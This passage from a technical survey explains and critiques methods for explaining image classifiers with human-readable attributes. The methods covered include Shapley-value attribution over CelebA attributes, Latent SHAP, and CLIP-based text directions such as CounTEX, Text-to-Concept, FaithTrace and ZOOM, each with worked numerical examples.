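An exact calculation considers every subset of the *n* features, so the classifier must run on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> times, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes. Twelve attributes have only 4,096 subsets, whereas a 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels, and the number of subsets of those pixels has more than 4,900 digits.

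Even then, each subset usually requires an average over many other images. With 100 other images, twelve attributes require 409,600 altered images, so most methods estimate the values from random samples. A sample can consist of a random order of the attributes and one random image to supply the missing values. The method compares the scores just before and just after the attribute being valued is added, and averages this difference over many samples. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, 5,000 samples give a standard error of 0.004.

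Sampling also reduces the cost for pixels, or for larger patches of them, but the result is still a heat map.

### Swapping attribute values between images

A photograph can't leave a person's age or hair colour blank, so it isn't obvious how to compute a score with some attributes unknown. To get around this, de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, take the unknown attributes from other photographs. They encode the photograph *x* and a random photograph *x*′ into latent vectors whose coordinates correspond to attributes. They keep the coordinates of *x* for the attributes in *S*, take the rest from *x*′, decode the combination and run the classifier on it. The value function is the average over many choices of *x*′:

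*v*(*S*) = E<sub>*x*′</sub> [ *f*( *x̃*( *z<sub>S</sub>*(*x*), *z*<sub>rest</sub>(*x*′) ) ) ].

Here *f* is the classifier's probability for the class in question and *x̃* is the decoder. Suppose *x* shows a smiling young woman, *x*′ shows an unsmiling older man with glasses, and *S* contains only "Smile". The decoded image should show the older man with his glasses and her smile.

When *S* contains every attribute, the decoded image is the reconstruction of *x*, so the values add up to the reconstruction's score minus the average score. If the classifier scores the original photograph differently, the explanation divides the wrong score among the attributes. This is the label stability problem again.

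The features can come from any transformation the user can compute and reverse. De Mijolla and colleagues also used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of fine and coarse wave patterns and has an exact inverse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, an ordinary classifier depended on fine patterns, while one trained to resist adversarial attacks depended mainly on coarse ones. Blurring removes fine patterns, so a developer could use these features to investigate sensitivity to blur without "Blurry" labels.

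### What made a face "attractive"

De Mijolla and colleagues explained a small network trained to predict the "Attractive" label in CelebA. The network predicted it correctly for 78.7% of test photographs. They replaced the encoder and decoder with STGAN, a network that changes a photograph's labelled attributes directly.

They also included an "unlabelled" bar, which measures how much the score depends on everything STGAN's attributes don't describe. DBA-ATT's surrogate can't measure this. To vary the unlabelled part, they took a different photograph and used STGAN to give it the labelled attributes of the original. For example, if the original shows a young, blond woman, the replacement is another person edited to look like a young, blond woman.

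Gender had the largest average influence across the dataset, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered considerably. De Mijolla and colleagues trace the result for gender to the labels, because women in CelebA are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled "Attractive". These averages add up to the average probability the classifier gives to the correct label, minus what it would give if the labels were shuffled, so they show which attributes the classifier's success depends on.

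The classifier classified one young man as unattractive; being male contributed to that decision, and being young counted against it. It classified another young man as attractive, and the unlabelled bar accounted for much of that decision. A user would learn from this that the list doesn't cover the main reasons for the decision, but not which attributes to add.

Some influential edits were hard to see. Changing "Young" barely altered the first man's picture but significantly changed the score. De Mijolla and colleagues ran the classifier on a series of such edits and concluded that it does use this pattern. But this check also relied on STGAN. If STGAN leaves faint traces in the pixels whenever it changes "Young", and the classifier responds to those traces, the check would give the same result. Repeating it with another editing network would help rule this out.

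The value for gender also depends on what else STGAN changes when it changes gender. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports that "Male" has a correlation of −0.79 with lipstick and −0.67 with heavy make-up in CelebA's labels. If STGAN adds make-up when it makes a face female, and make-up isn't one of the chosen attributes, the value for "Male" includes part of the effect of make-up.

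The researchers also tested the method on a classifier that detects slightly open mouths. The explanation correctly attributed the prediction mainly to "Mouth Slightly Open". But this attribute is easy to edit and directly defines the class, so the result is weaker evidence that the method works for gender or age.

### Known rules for shapes and digits

De Mijolla and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier whose rule they knew. The dSprites dataset contains images of simple white figures that differ in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The classifier sorted these images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half. Its output should therefore depend on vertical position and size, and the explanations gave those two properties most of the credit.

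The attributions were also correct for a single example, a large shape near the bottom of the image with no white pixels in the top half. The shape's position received most of the credit for the lowest class. Its size received a negative value because large shapes usually have more white pixels in the top half.

The researchers took latent coordinates from a VAE trained without labels and rotated them so that two lined up with horizontal and vertical position. Locatello and colleagues had shown that unlabelled images don't determine which axes to choose, but the researchers could choose them because they already knew which attributes the coordinates should match. The test therefore supports the calculation when the coordinates match the attributes, but it doesn't show that an unsupervised VAE can find such coordinates.

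For handwritten digits from MNIST, the rule was whether the digit encloses a hole. The digit's identity mattered most, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. As expected, writing style and stroke thickness also mattered, because an open 4 has no hole and a thick stroke can fill one in.

This time the latent coordinates were entangled. Changing the stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole, and changing the writing style could turn a 7 into a 9. Some of the credit for "writing style" may belong to the digit, because a 9 has a hole and a 7 doesn't. De Mijolla and colleagues say that this can slightly corrupt an explanation. The Shapley formula can't correct this, since it only divides the score changes that the edits produce.

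### Comparing a face with its altered version

*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) compares each face with one altered version of it, which is less abstract than an average over other photographs. It uses the same shift predictor as the necessity and sufficiency scores, and its attributes are blond hair, heavy make-up, baldness, youth and maleness. The empty set stands for the original face, the full set for the face with all five attributes changed, and any other set for the face with only the attributes in that set changed. Each explanation therefore needs only 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 images and no random sampling.

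For one generated face, the changes were more baldness and maleness, and less youth, make-up and blond hair. The attractiveness score fell from 0.73 to 0.12. The Shapley values were:

| Change | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| More baldness | −0.34 |
| Less youth | −0.28 |
| Less blond hair | −0.03 |
| Less make-up | −0.02 |
| More maleness | +0.07 |

They add up to −0.60, which matches the drop of 0.61 apart from rounding. For another face, more maleness lowered the score by 0.05.

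The shift predictor's side effects also influence how credit is divided. If adding baldness already makes a face look male, "more maleness" gets credit only for the rest of gender's effect. Lahiri and colleagues plan to add a causal diagram to prevent such unintended changes.

### Changing an attribute or only observing it

The value function also depends on whether knowing an attribute means setting it and leaving the others as they are, or observing it and updating one's expectations about the others.

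*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with two features that always have the same value. For example, suppose half the people wear both lipstick and heavy make-up, the other half wear neither, and the classifier's score is 1 with lipstick and 0 without. The face to explain has both lipstick and heavy make-up.

| Known about the face | Score after setting it | Score after observing it |
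|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy make-up | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we set the make-up attribute ourselves, we learn nothing about lipstick, so the expected score stays at 0.5. Lipstick then gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and make-up gets zero. If we instead observe that a person wears make-up, we learn that they also wear lipstick, so the expected score rises to 1. Each attribute then gets 0.25, even though the classifier ignores make-up.

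Janzing and colleagues argue that setting is the right way to explain a classifier, because its inputs cause its output however the attributes are related in the world. They criticise the popular software package SHAP, whose designers defined the values by observing and used setting only as an approximation. This encouraged others to bring the calculation closer to observing, which by this argument made it worse.

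Some researchers prefer to give credit for observed associations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement. A classifier may use one attribute as a stand-in for another, and one side wants the explanation to reveal this indirect influence. The other side finds it paradoxical to credit an attribute when changing it would have no effect. Using observed associations requires a model of how the attributes depend on one another, while setting attribute values creates combinations that the classifier has never encountered, such as lipstick without other make-up in the example.

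*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses a causal model, as Bjøru and colleagues later did for sufficiency. If gender affects whether people wear lipstick, gender gets credit for the score of a classifier that responds only to lipstick. An attribute that doesn't affect the score, either directly or through other attributes, gets zero credit.

The choice of value function makes no difference if the attributes are independent, but CelebA's aren't. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore ask researchers to report it along with the results.

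### Estimating scores from similar examples

To set attributes, the value function of de Mijolla and colleagues needs a decoder or editing network that can produce an image with any chosen combination. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) argue in *Latent SHAP* that such a reverse map is often impractical. Their method needs only the forward map, a network that predicts attributes from an image.

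The method starts with a sample of background photographs, whose attributes the network predicts. It then builds two sets of combinations by replacing some of each background photograph's pixels, or some of its predicted attributes, with those of the photograph to be explained.

The pixel mixtures are images, so both networks can process them, producing a reference collection of attribute vectors paired with classifier scores. The attribute mixtures are only lists of numbers, so the classifier can't score them. Latent SHAP estimates each one's score as a weighted average of the scores in the reference collection, with more weight on similar examples. It then averages these estimates for each subset of attributes and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the Shapley values.

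For example, the method can estimate the score of a smiling older woman without an image of that exact combination. If the reference collection contains two similar examples with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first has twice the weight of the second, the estimate is 0.53.

The printed formula, however, gives similar examples little extra weight. It calculates a closeness between 0 and 1 and makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to that closeness. A perfect match therefore gets at most *e* (about 2.7) times the weight of an example with nothing in common. One perfect match alongside 199 such examples would get 1.3% of the total weight, so the estimate would stay close to the overall average. If the software uses this formula, the Shapley values will generally be too small.

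### A test with a known inverse

Bitton and colleagues tested Latent SHAP against a correct answer using artificial data with eight numbers per example. They trained a classifier to predict whether the sum of the first four exceeded the sum of the last four. The principal components, which are a rotation of the eight numbers, served as the attributes. Because a rotation is easy to reverse, the researchers could calculate ordinary Shapley values through the inverse and check whether Latent SHAP gave the same values without it.

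With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of values was 0.93 over 500 test cases. A simpler approach, which calculated Shapley values for the original eight numbers and then rotated them, did very poorly. Bitton and colleagues also added random noise to the attributes. With noise below 15% of each attribute's standard deviation and more than 100 background examples, the similarity remained between 0.78 and 0.90.

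These results apply less well to faces. The rotation keeps all the information in the original numbers, but many different photographs share the same 39 attributes, and the classifier may score them differently. Cosine similarity also compares only the relative sizes of the values, so it can't reveal whether all of them are too small. Because the data were Gaussian, the principal components are independent, apart from sampling error. Setting a component to a value and observing it at that value therefore give the same answer, so the test can't show which one Latent SHAP measures.

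On CelebA, Bitton and colleagues explained an attractiveness classifier with the other 39 attributes. Across the dataset, the values matched the attributes' correlations with the "Attractive" label, such as a positive influence for heavy make-up and a negative one for "Male". But a method that measured only what accompanies an attribute would also reproduce these correlations. The values for single faces also depended on the size of the background sample. For one face, "High Cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background photographs, but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

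### The two methods side by side

Suppose a classifier responds only to lipstick, but the user's list includes "Male" and not lipstick. In the data, 80% of women and no men wear lipstick. Latent SHAP estimates a woman's score from the scores of other women, which average 0.8, and a man's from those of other men, which average 0. "Male" therefore gets credit for the effect of lipstick. Swapping attributes gives "Male" no credit if the editing network doesn't change the lips. The unlabelled bar then correctly shows the effect.

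| | De Mijolla and colleagues | Bitton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score for a new combination | Classifier's output on an edited image | Average output for similar examples |
| Unlisted lipstick | Counts as unlabelled, unless editing gender also changes the lips | Counts towards "Male" |
| Bearded women | Score depends on the quality of the edit | Score comes from bearded men and clean-shaven women |
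| What the user needs | Decoder or editing network | Attribute predictor |

The swapping method thus measures what changing an attribute does, to the extent that the editing network changes nothing else. Latent SHAP sets the listed attributes independently of one another, but its estimate of the result also reflects whatever usually accompanies them. If lipstick were also on the list, Latent SHAP could learn from the women without lipstick that gender alone makes no difference, but it would still have no examples of men with lipstick.

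An auditor can use Latent SHAP to find attributes worth investigating, particularly when no suitable editing network exists. To show that the classifier responds to gender itself, the auditor needs edited images, or real photographs that match in everything but gender.

### Explaining one CelebA attribute with the other 39

An earlier method also divides a score among attributes, but learns the division instead of calculating Shapley values. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, trained one network to predict all 40 CelebA attributes. They then chose one of them, such as "Attractive", and expressed its score *ŷ* through the other 39 scores:

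*ŷ* ≈ *α*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>39</sub>*y*<sub>39</sub> + *b*.

The explainer, a second network with 152 layers, computes new weights *α* for every photograph. Each product *α<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* is one attribute's contribution to the prediction. An absent attribute can contribute too. In one example, a negative score for "Goatee" multiplied by a negative weight raises the face's predicted attractiveness.

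The explainer trains only to reproduce *ŷ*, and many sets of weights can do that. If *ŷ* − *b* is 6 and two attribute scores are 3 and 2, then the weights (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1.5) all fit exactly. The explainer may therefore assign all of *ŷ* − *b* to a few attributes, whatever the first network uses. Chen and colleagues call this bias-interpreting.

To prevent it, they calculate a rough weight for each attribute in advance. They take a layer that all 40 predictions share and move its activity slightly in the direction that most increases attribute *i*. The prior weight is the resulting change in the target score divided by the change in the attribute's score:

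*w<sub>i</sub>* = (∇*ŷ* · ∇*y<sub>i</sub>*) / ‖∇*y<sub>i</sub>*‖².

If the gradients are (1, 1) for the target and (0, 2) for the attribute, the prior weight is 2/4 = 0.5. A penalty keeps the learned weights roughly proportional to these prior weights. The penalty's strength falls with the square root of the number of passes through the data, so the prior mainly guides early training.

The prior had less effect on how evenly the explainer spread credit for faces than for animals. Chen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when more attributes share the credit. For the four facial targets, the prior raised the average entropy only from 3.14 to 3.20. When they explained animal classifiers through hundreds of filters that detect body parts, it rose from 4.39 to 5.93 for VGG-16. Entropy doesn't show whether the credit is correct, so for dogs they also switched off the filters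 for each part and compared the effect with the explainer's figure. The prior reduced the average error from 16.4% to 8.9% of the classifier's output. They report no such comparison for faces.

The explainer's total score predicted "Attractive" correctly for 74.9% of faces, compared with 81.5% for the original network. For "Male", the figures were 97.7% and 98.7%. Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as information that the other 39 attributes can't express. But the explainer computes new weights for each image, and a flexible enough explainer could reproduce any score with a single attribute by setting *α*<sub>1</sub> = (*ŷ* − *b*)/*y*<sub>1</sub>. The gap could therefore just as well come from imperfect training, and a small gap wouldn't prove that the attributes are sufficient.

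The explainer takes less computation to use than Shapley values because it needs only one run per photograph. But when two attributes always appear together in the ordinary photographs it trains on, it can't learn from those photographs which one matters. Although the prior depends on small changes inside the network, entanglement can distort it too.

### Recent work with Shapley values

Other methods avoid editing images by calculating Shapley values inside the network. ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), divides a completeness score among the concepts. This score measures how much of the classifier's accuracy the concept scores alone can recover. The original method discovers its concepts, but *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies ConceptSHAP to concept activation vectors for concepts chosen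 in advance. The resulting Shapley values describe the model's behaviour over a dataset and can't explain an individual decision. A concept can also receive credit for helping to predict the class, even if the original classifier doesn't use it.

In a concept bottleneck, the calculation can change the concept scores directly. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. The user gets the names of the five most important concepts, each with a heat map showing where it appears. Any information leaked into a concept's score counts towards that concept's contribution.

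Park and He applied Shapley values to CelebA's labels without using images. They trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict "Attractive" from the other 39 labels. It was 79% accurate, about the same as de Mijolla and colleagues' image classifier, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Youth, lipstick, heavy make-up and smiling generally raised the predicted attractiveness, while "Male", "Chubby" and "Eyeglasses" lowered it. This setup has no encoder or editing network that could distort the result, but it explains the tree model, not a classifier of photographs. Park and He interpret the values as associations rather than effects of changing a face.

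They also trained separate models for faces labelled male and female. Smiling, lipstick and an oval face generally raised the score in the female model and lowered it in the male one, while heavy make-up raised it in both. Smiling also generally raised the score in the model for all faces, so a user who looked only at that model's summary would miss that smiling generally lowered the score for men.

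## Naming attributes in words instead of labelling examples

Park and He could divide a score among 39 attributes because CelebA has labels for all of them. It has no labels for freckles or harsh lighting, so an auditor who wants to ask about those must first collect and label photographs. Esser and colleagues reduced this work to drawing two sketches. With CLIP, the network CASL used to find units for "smiling", the auditor only has to type a phrase, but the attribute is then whatever CLIP associates with that phrase.

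### How CLIP connects words with images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pre-training. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. The encoders were trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it between the image and the other texts in the batch. The vector for a photograph of a dog on a beach therefore ends up close to the vector for the sentence "a dog on a beach".

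This lets CLIP classify images "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples of the classes. It encodes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence encoding is closest to the image's.

The same comparison gives a rough score for any attribute, but the raw cosine is hard to interpret. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with "a blurry photo of a face". Most of that phrase describes a photo of a face, so a sharp portrait would also score well. If the cosine with "a photo of a face" is 0.24, only the extra 0.03 suggests blur.

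### Turning a phrase into a direction

In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues use this subtraction to define an attribute direction. For stripes, their method, CounTEX, computes

*v* = CLIP<sub>text</sub>("A photo of striped object") − CLIP<sub>text</sub>("A photo of object")

and scales the result to length 1. The reasoning is that a prompt's vector is roughly the sum of what its parts contribute. Both prompts contain "a photo of object", so the subtraction cancels that contribution and leaves the one from "striped".

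For example, suppose the neutral prompt has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the striped one has (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The two vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.87. Their difference is (0, −0.16, 0.48), or (0, −0.32, 0.95) after scaling, which points almost entirely along the third coordinate. Subtraction also helps because CLIP's text vectors tend to occupy a different region of the space from its image vectors. Moving an image towards a text vector partly moves it towards text in general, but using the difference between two text vectors largely avoids this.

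The wording depends on the type of attribute. For instance, CounTEX uses "A photo of object made of {}" for a material and "A photo of object on {}" for a scene.

### Importance scores for typed attributes

CounTEX then calculates how much of each attribute it would have to add or remove to make the classifier choose another class. Abid and colleagues did the same with directions learned from example images, in the classifier's own latent space. CounTEX's directions are in CLIP's space. To convert between the two spaces, it trains one small network, *P*, to predict an image's CLIP vector from the classifier's latent vector *z*, and another, *Q*, to do the reverse. The training needs images but no labels. A final round of training also penalises the difference between *z* and *Q*(*P*(*z*)).

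With directions *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>n</sub>* for the user's attributes, the altered latent vector is

*z*′ = *Q*(*P*(*z*) + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*).

The rest of the classifier processes *z*′, and CounTEX adjusts the weights *w* to minimise

loss(target class, prediction for *z*′) + 0.1(|*w*|<sub>1</sub> + |*w*|<sub>2</sub>) + 0.1 · (mean squared change in the CLIP vector).

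The second term favours small weights on few attributes, and the third keeps the altered vector close to the original. The search stops once the class changes, and the weights are the importance scores. A positive score means the image needs more of the attribute to reach the target class, and a negative score means it needs less.

In one example, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. To change the prediction to "hippopotamus", CounTEX added mostly "water" and removed mostly "field". When Kim, Oh and colleagues edited the picture to put the animal in water, the classifier identified it correctly. They also found that many hippopotamuses in the training images were in water, while the rhinoceroses were usually in fields. The edit is good evidence for the explanation because it tested the explanation on an actual picture.

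Other scores are harder to believe. "Monastery" is among the six most important concepts for turning a polar bear into a grizzly bear, along with "brown", "white" and "snow".

The round trip through CLIP's space can also change a decision. For a ResNet-50, the normalised squared error on unseen images was 0.22 on the way into CLIP's space and 0.23 on the way back. Two pictures of the same class differed by 0.68 and 0.77 respectively, so the maps preserve a good deal of detail. But a few stripes may change the vector by less than the error. A user can apply the label stability test here by setting all the weights to zero and checking whether the classifier still gives the same class.

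### Words compared with example images

Kim, Oh and colleagues compared CounTEX with the method of Abid and colleagues on two datasets that list the attributes of each class. AwA2 covers 50 kinds of animal, and CUB covers 200 species of bird. In an explanation of how to turn a zebra into a polar bear, attributes that only polar bears have should score higher than those that only zebras have. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random attribute of the first kind outscores a random one of the second. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

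| Classifier | Dataset | Attributes from images | Attributes from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear layer | Animals | 0.644 | 0.813 |
| CLIP with a linear layer | Birds | 0.707 | 0.789 |
| ResNet-18 | Animals | 0.611 | 0.731 |
| ResNet-18 | Birds | 0.698 | 0.775 |
| ResNet-50 | Animals | 0.581 | 0.732 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 0.681 | 0.734 |

Text-based directions do better in every comparison, but the image-based directions came from Google image searches rather than carefully labelled photographs. The test also compares the explanations with facts about the animals, not with what the classifier uses. CLIP was trained on many captions about zebras, so its directions could do well even for a classifier that ignores stripes.

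Kim, Oh and colleagues also argue that image-based directions are unstable. Two random samples of 30 images gave directions for "stripe" with a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and the resulting explanations often ranked the concepts very differently. CounTEX's rankings hardly changed when they reworded the prompts. However, Abid and colleagues used about three times as many images per concept, which should give steadier directions. Consistent rankings may still be wrong, since the same CLIP model encodes every wording.

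Defining attributes in text avoided a clear mistake made by an image-based method. Pictures of grass are mostly green, so an image-based direction for "grass" also contains green. When explaining what would change a classifier's prediction from green apple to strawberry, the image-based method gave "grass" a large negative score, though the picture had no grass. CounTEX, which uses text, correctly gave that score to "green".

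### An affine map from any classifier to CLIP

A simpler connection between a classifier and CLIP is often enough. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, use an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

*h*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*.

They pass ImageNet's training images through both networks and choose *W* and *b* to minimise the average of

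‖*Wz* + *b* − CLIP<sub>image</sub>(*x*)‖².

This is ordinary least squares, with a separate linear regression for each CLIP coordinate. For a latent vector with 2,048 entries and a CLIP vector with 512, *W* has about a million entries. The user fits *W* once, and each new attribute then requires only a few prompts. The method puts the attribute's phrase into several templates, averages the text vectors of the resulting prompts, and takes the cosine between that average and *h*(*z*).

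Moayeri and colleagues chose such a restricted map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of what it translates. To test the map, they measured *R*², the share of the variation in the target vectors that it reproduces. They also mapped one network's vectors into another's latent space, classified them with the second network's final layer, and measured how much of the second network's accuracy remained. Maps into CLIP's space worked well for many kinds of network, but maps out of it worked less well, probably because CLIP's vectors are shorter.

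The mapped vectors also made sense to people. When the researchers ranked ImageNet's classes by similarity to "red food", American lobster was near the top. Within that class, cooked lobsters scored highest and uncooked ones lowest.

The most relevant test used RIVAL10, a dataset with human attribute labels. Scores for typed attributes predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.8, so in about one comparison in five, an image without the attribute scored higher than one with it. A concept bottleneck built on these scores still classified 93.8% of images correctly, though leakage could explain part of that accuracy.

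### What the map can get wrong

The least-squares formula shows exactly what a typed attribute becomes. If *t* is the text vector, its product with the mapped vector is

*t*·*h*(*z*) = (*W*<sup>T</sup>*t*)·*z* + *t*·*b*.

This is a linear annotator with weights *W*<sup>T</sup>*t*. Because *W* comes from a regression, these weights equal

*W*<sup>T</sup>*t* = *Σ*<sup>−1</sup>cov(*z*, *t*·CLIP<sub>image</sub>(*x*)),

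where *Σ* is again the covariance matrix of the latent coordinates. We would get the same weights by letting CLIP score every training image for the phrase and fitting a linear regression to its scores. Typing an attribute therefore doesn't remove the labels but makes CLIP the labeller.

CLIP's associations carry over into the explanation. Suppose CLIP gives women higher scores for "lipstick" even when they wear none, because captions that mention lipstick usually accompany pictures of women. The fitted direction will then also encode gender, and a classifier that responds to gender will appear to respond to lipstick. Human labels can cause the same problem, but a user can inspect the labelled photographs, which isn't possible with the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP was trained on.

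However, the mapped vector keeps some information from the original network instead of fully copying CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues found that some networks trained only on ImageNet recognised colours better through the map than CLIP did, although CLIP was about three times as large.

A good overall fit can also hide the loss of a single attribute. If blur accounts for 2% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, a map with an *R*² of 0.9 could miss blur completely. If the classifier has discarded an attribute, the regression will use whatever correlates with it. For example, if *z* contains gender but not lipstick, the best linear prediction of "lipstick" is based on gender, and the user still gets a direction called "lipstick". Typed attributes therefore still need some labels for testing, though not for training. A hundred or so labelled photographs per attribute would reveal many of these errors,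 provided they include rare combinations such as women without lipstick.

The quality of the map also depends on the images used to fit it. A map fitted to ImageNet's animals and objects may work poorly for a classifier of faces. Since fitting needs no labels, the user can refit the map on images of faces.

### Ranking descriptions by their influence

A high cosine with "feeding on ground" suggests that a picture shows a bird feeding on the ground. It doesn't show that the classifier used this. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, therefore rank descriptions by how much they would change the class score. Their method, FaithTrace, uses the affine map of Moayeri and colleagues and starts from the cosine

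*s* = cos(*h*(*z*), *t*).

It then finds the direction in the classifier's latent space that raises this cosine fastest:

*v* = ∂*s*/∂*z* = *W*<sup>T</sup>(*t* − *sĥ*) / ‖*h*(*z*)‖,

where *t* and *ĥ* are the text vector and the mapped image vector, both scaled to length 1. Subtracting *sĥ* removes the part of the description that the image already matches. FaithTrace scales *v* to length 1 and computes the influence on class *c*,

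*I* = ∇*f<sub>c</sub>*(*z*)·*v*.

This is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, with a text-based direction in place of one learned from images.

Suppose the map leaves vectors unchanged, the image has the vector (1, 0, 0), and the gradient of the class score is (0.5, −0.1, 0.4). The description "feeding on ground" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "orange plumage" has (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Description | Cosine with image | Direction *v* | Influence |
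|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding on ground | 0.8 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.1 |
| Orange plumage | 0.6 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 |

Ranking by similarity puts "feeding on ground" first, although moving towards it lowers the class score. Ranking by influence puts "orange plumage" first. Yamauchi and colleagues show a real case like this for a brambling, a small finch, where similarity gave a phrase about feeding on the ground and FaithTrace gave "orange mottled plumage".

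They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and five classifiers. For each picture, two language models wrote 130 candidate descriptions, though a user could supply a list instead. The comparison also included TEXTER, their earlier method, which compares the descriptions with a synthetic image of the features that matter most to the decision. The results for the top description with a ResNet-50 were:

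| Method | Average influence | Share with negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Similarity (Text-to-Concept) | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

FaithTrace was bound to score highest in this comparison, because it picks the candidate with the highest influence, which is also what the table measures. It also scored highest in a second test, which moved the latent vector by 1% to 32% of its length and recorded the classifier's confidence. But that test used the same directions and the same map, so an error in the map would affect both the method and its evaluation.

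With random choice, 85.5% of the descriptions appear to count against the class, which is odd because they came from language models asked for typical features of that class. The gap between CLIP's text and image regions may be responsible. FaithTrace doesn't subtract a neutral prompt, so all its directions may share a component that points towards text in general and lowers the class score. Such a component would affect the rankings less than the signs, but it would make the percentages in the last column hard to interpret.

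Another concern is that *W* holds predictive weights instead of directions of change. Multiplying *v* by *Σ* would give a direction closer to the pattern that Pahde and colleagues recommend. Scaling every direction to length 1 also discards the length of *v*, which is useful because a very short *v* can mean that the map hardly represents the description.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked what the directions contain by generating images whose latent vectors lay far along them. The image for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feathery textures, and the one for "perched on rock" showed rock. These examples are encouraging but few, and all concern features that are easy to see.

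Some descriptions name things a picture can't show. For a picture of a bullfrog, ranking by similarity selected "distinctive ribbit sound". CLIP has a vector for this phrase because captions mention it, and the vector probably lies near those of frog pictures. FaithTrace selected "basking on rocks" for the same picture, but its score measures only whether a direction raises the class score, not whether the words describe that direction. A "ribbit" direction made up of frog features could still rank first for another picture.

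FaithTrace may be most useful for explaining mistakes. When a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron, the method returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of that heron show wetlands. Similarity returned "bird in motion", which would fit many bird pictures. A developer could test the wetland explanation by changing the background, as Kim, Oh and colleagues did with the hippopotamus.

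### Editing faces along typed attributes

Working with images from the start avoids the map between latent spaces. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, generate faces with StyleGAN2 and edit them according to the user's phrases. For glasses, their method, ZOOM, begins with the familiar difference

Δ*t* = CLIP<sub>text</sub>("a face with Eyeglasses") − CLIP<sub>text</sub>("a face").

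A matrix *M* converts Δ*t* into changes of the generator's style coordinates. An earlier procedure builds *M* by changing one coordinate at a time and recording how the CLIP vector of the generated image changes. ZOOM ignores coordinates that barely respond to the phrase. It then searches, within a fixed limit, for the amount *w<sub>i</sub>* of each attribute that most changes the classifier's output.

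Two further terms in the loss restrict the search. One preserves the overall structure of the image. The other uses CLIP to keep the property under test unchanged, so that the search can't fool a classifier of eyeglasses by simply removing the glasses. The sensitivity to attribute *i* is the average change in the classifier's probability when the search may alter only that attribute:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = average of |*f*(original) − *f*(edited)|.

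Shorter hair and a less joyful expression made a classifier of perceived age rate faces as older. A classifier of eyeglasses was most sensitive to bushy eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows and glasses are close together. Using several attributes at once changed more decisions. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick to the list raised the share of reversed age decisions from 62% to 91%.

Luo and colleagues then planted a bias by training an age classifier on CelebA photographs in which nearly all the young people had bangs and nearly all the others had none. They report that "bangs" had the highest sensitivity, as it should.

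Luo and colleagues also compared typed attributes with labelled ones on this classifier. The labelled version edited faces with AttGAN, a network trained on 15 of CelebA's attributes. Like ZOOM, this version ranked bangs first, but it showed less sensitivity to the other attributes. The researchers think that training on labels separated the attributes better. If so, some of the sensitivity ZOOM measured for the other attributes came from side effects of its edits. The two versions also used different image generators, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. ZOOM's advantage is that it can test a new attribute as soon as the user types it, while AttGAN would need new labels and training.

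To measure side effects, Luo and colleagues used CLIP to score the attributes before and after each edit. The intended attribute usually changed most. But CLIP also supplied the edit directions, so if it confuses two attributes, its scores may not show that an edit changed both. A classifier trained on CelebA's labels would have been a more independent check. The researchers acknowledge that they assume CLIP is unbiased.

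In a partial check, people agreed 91% to 94% of the time that the edited faces still had the property the classifier was supposed to detect. They could tell edited faces from real photographs 62% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

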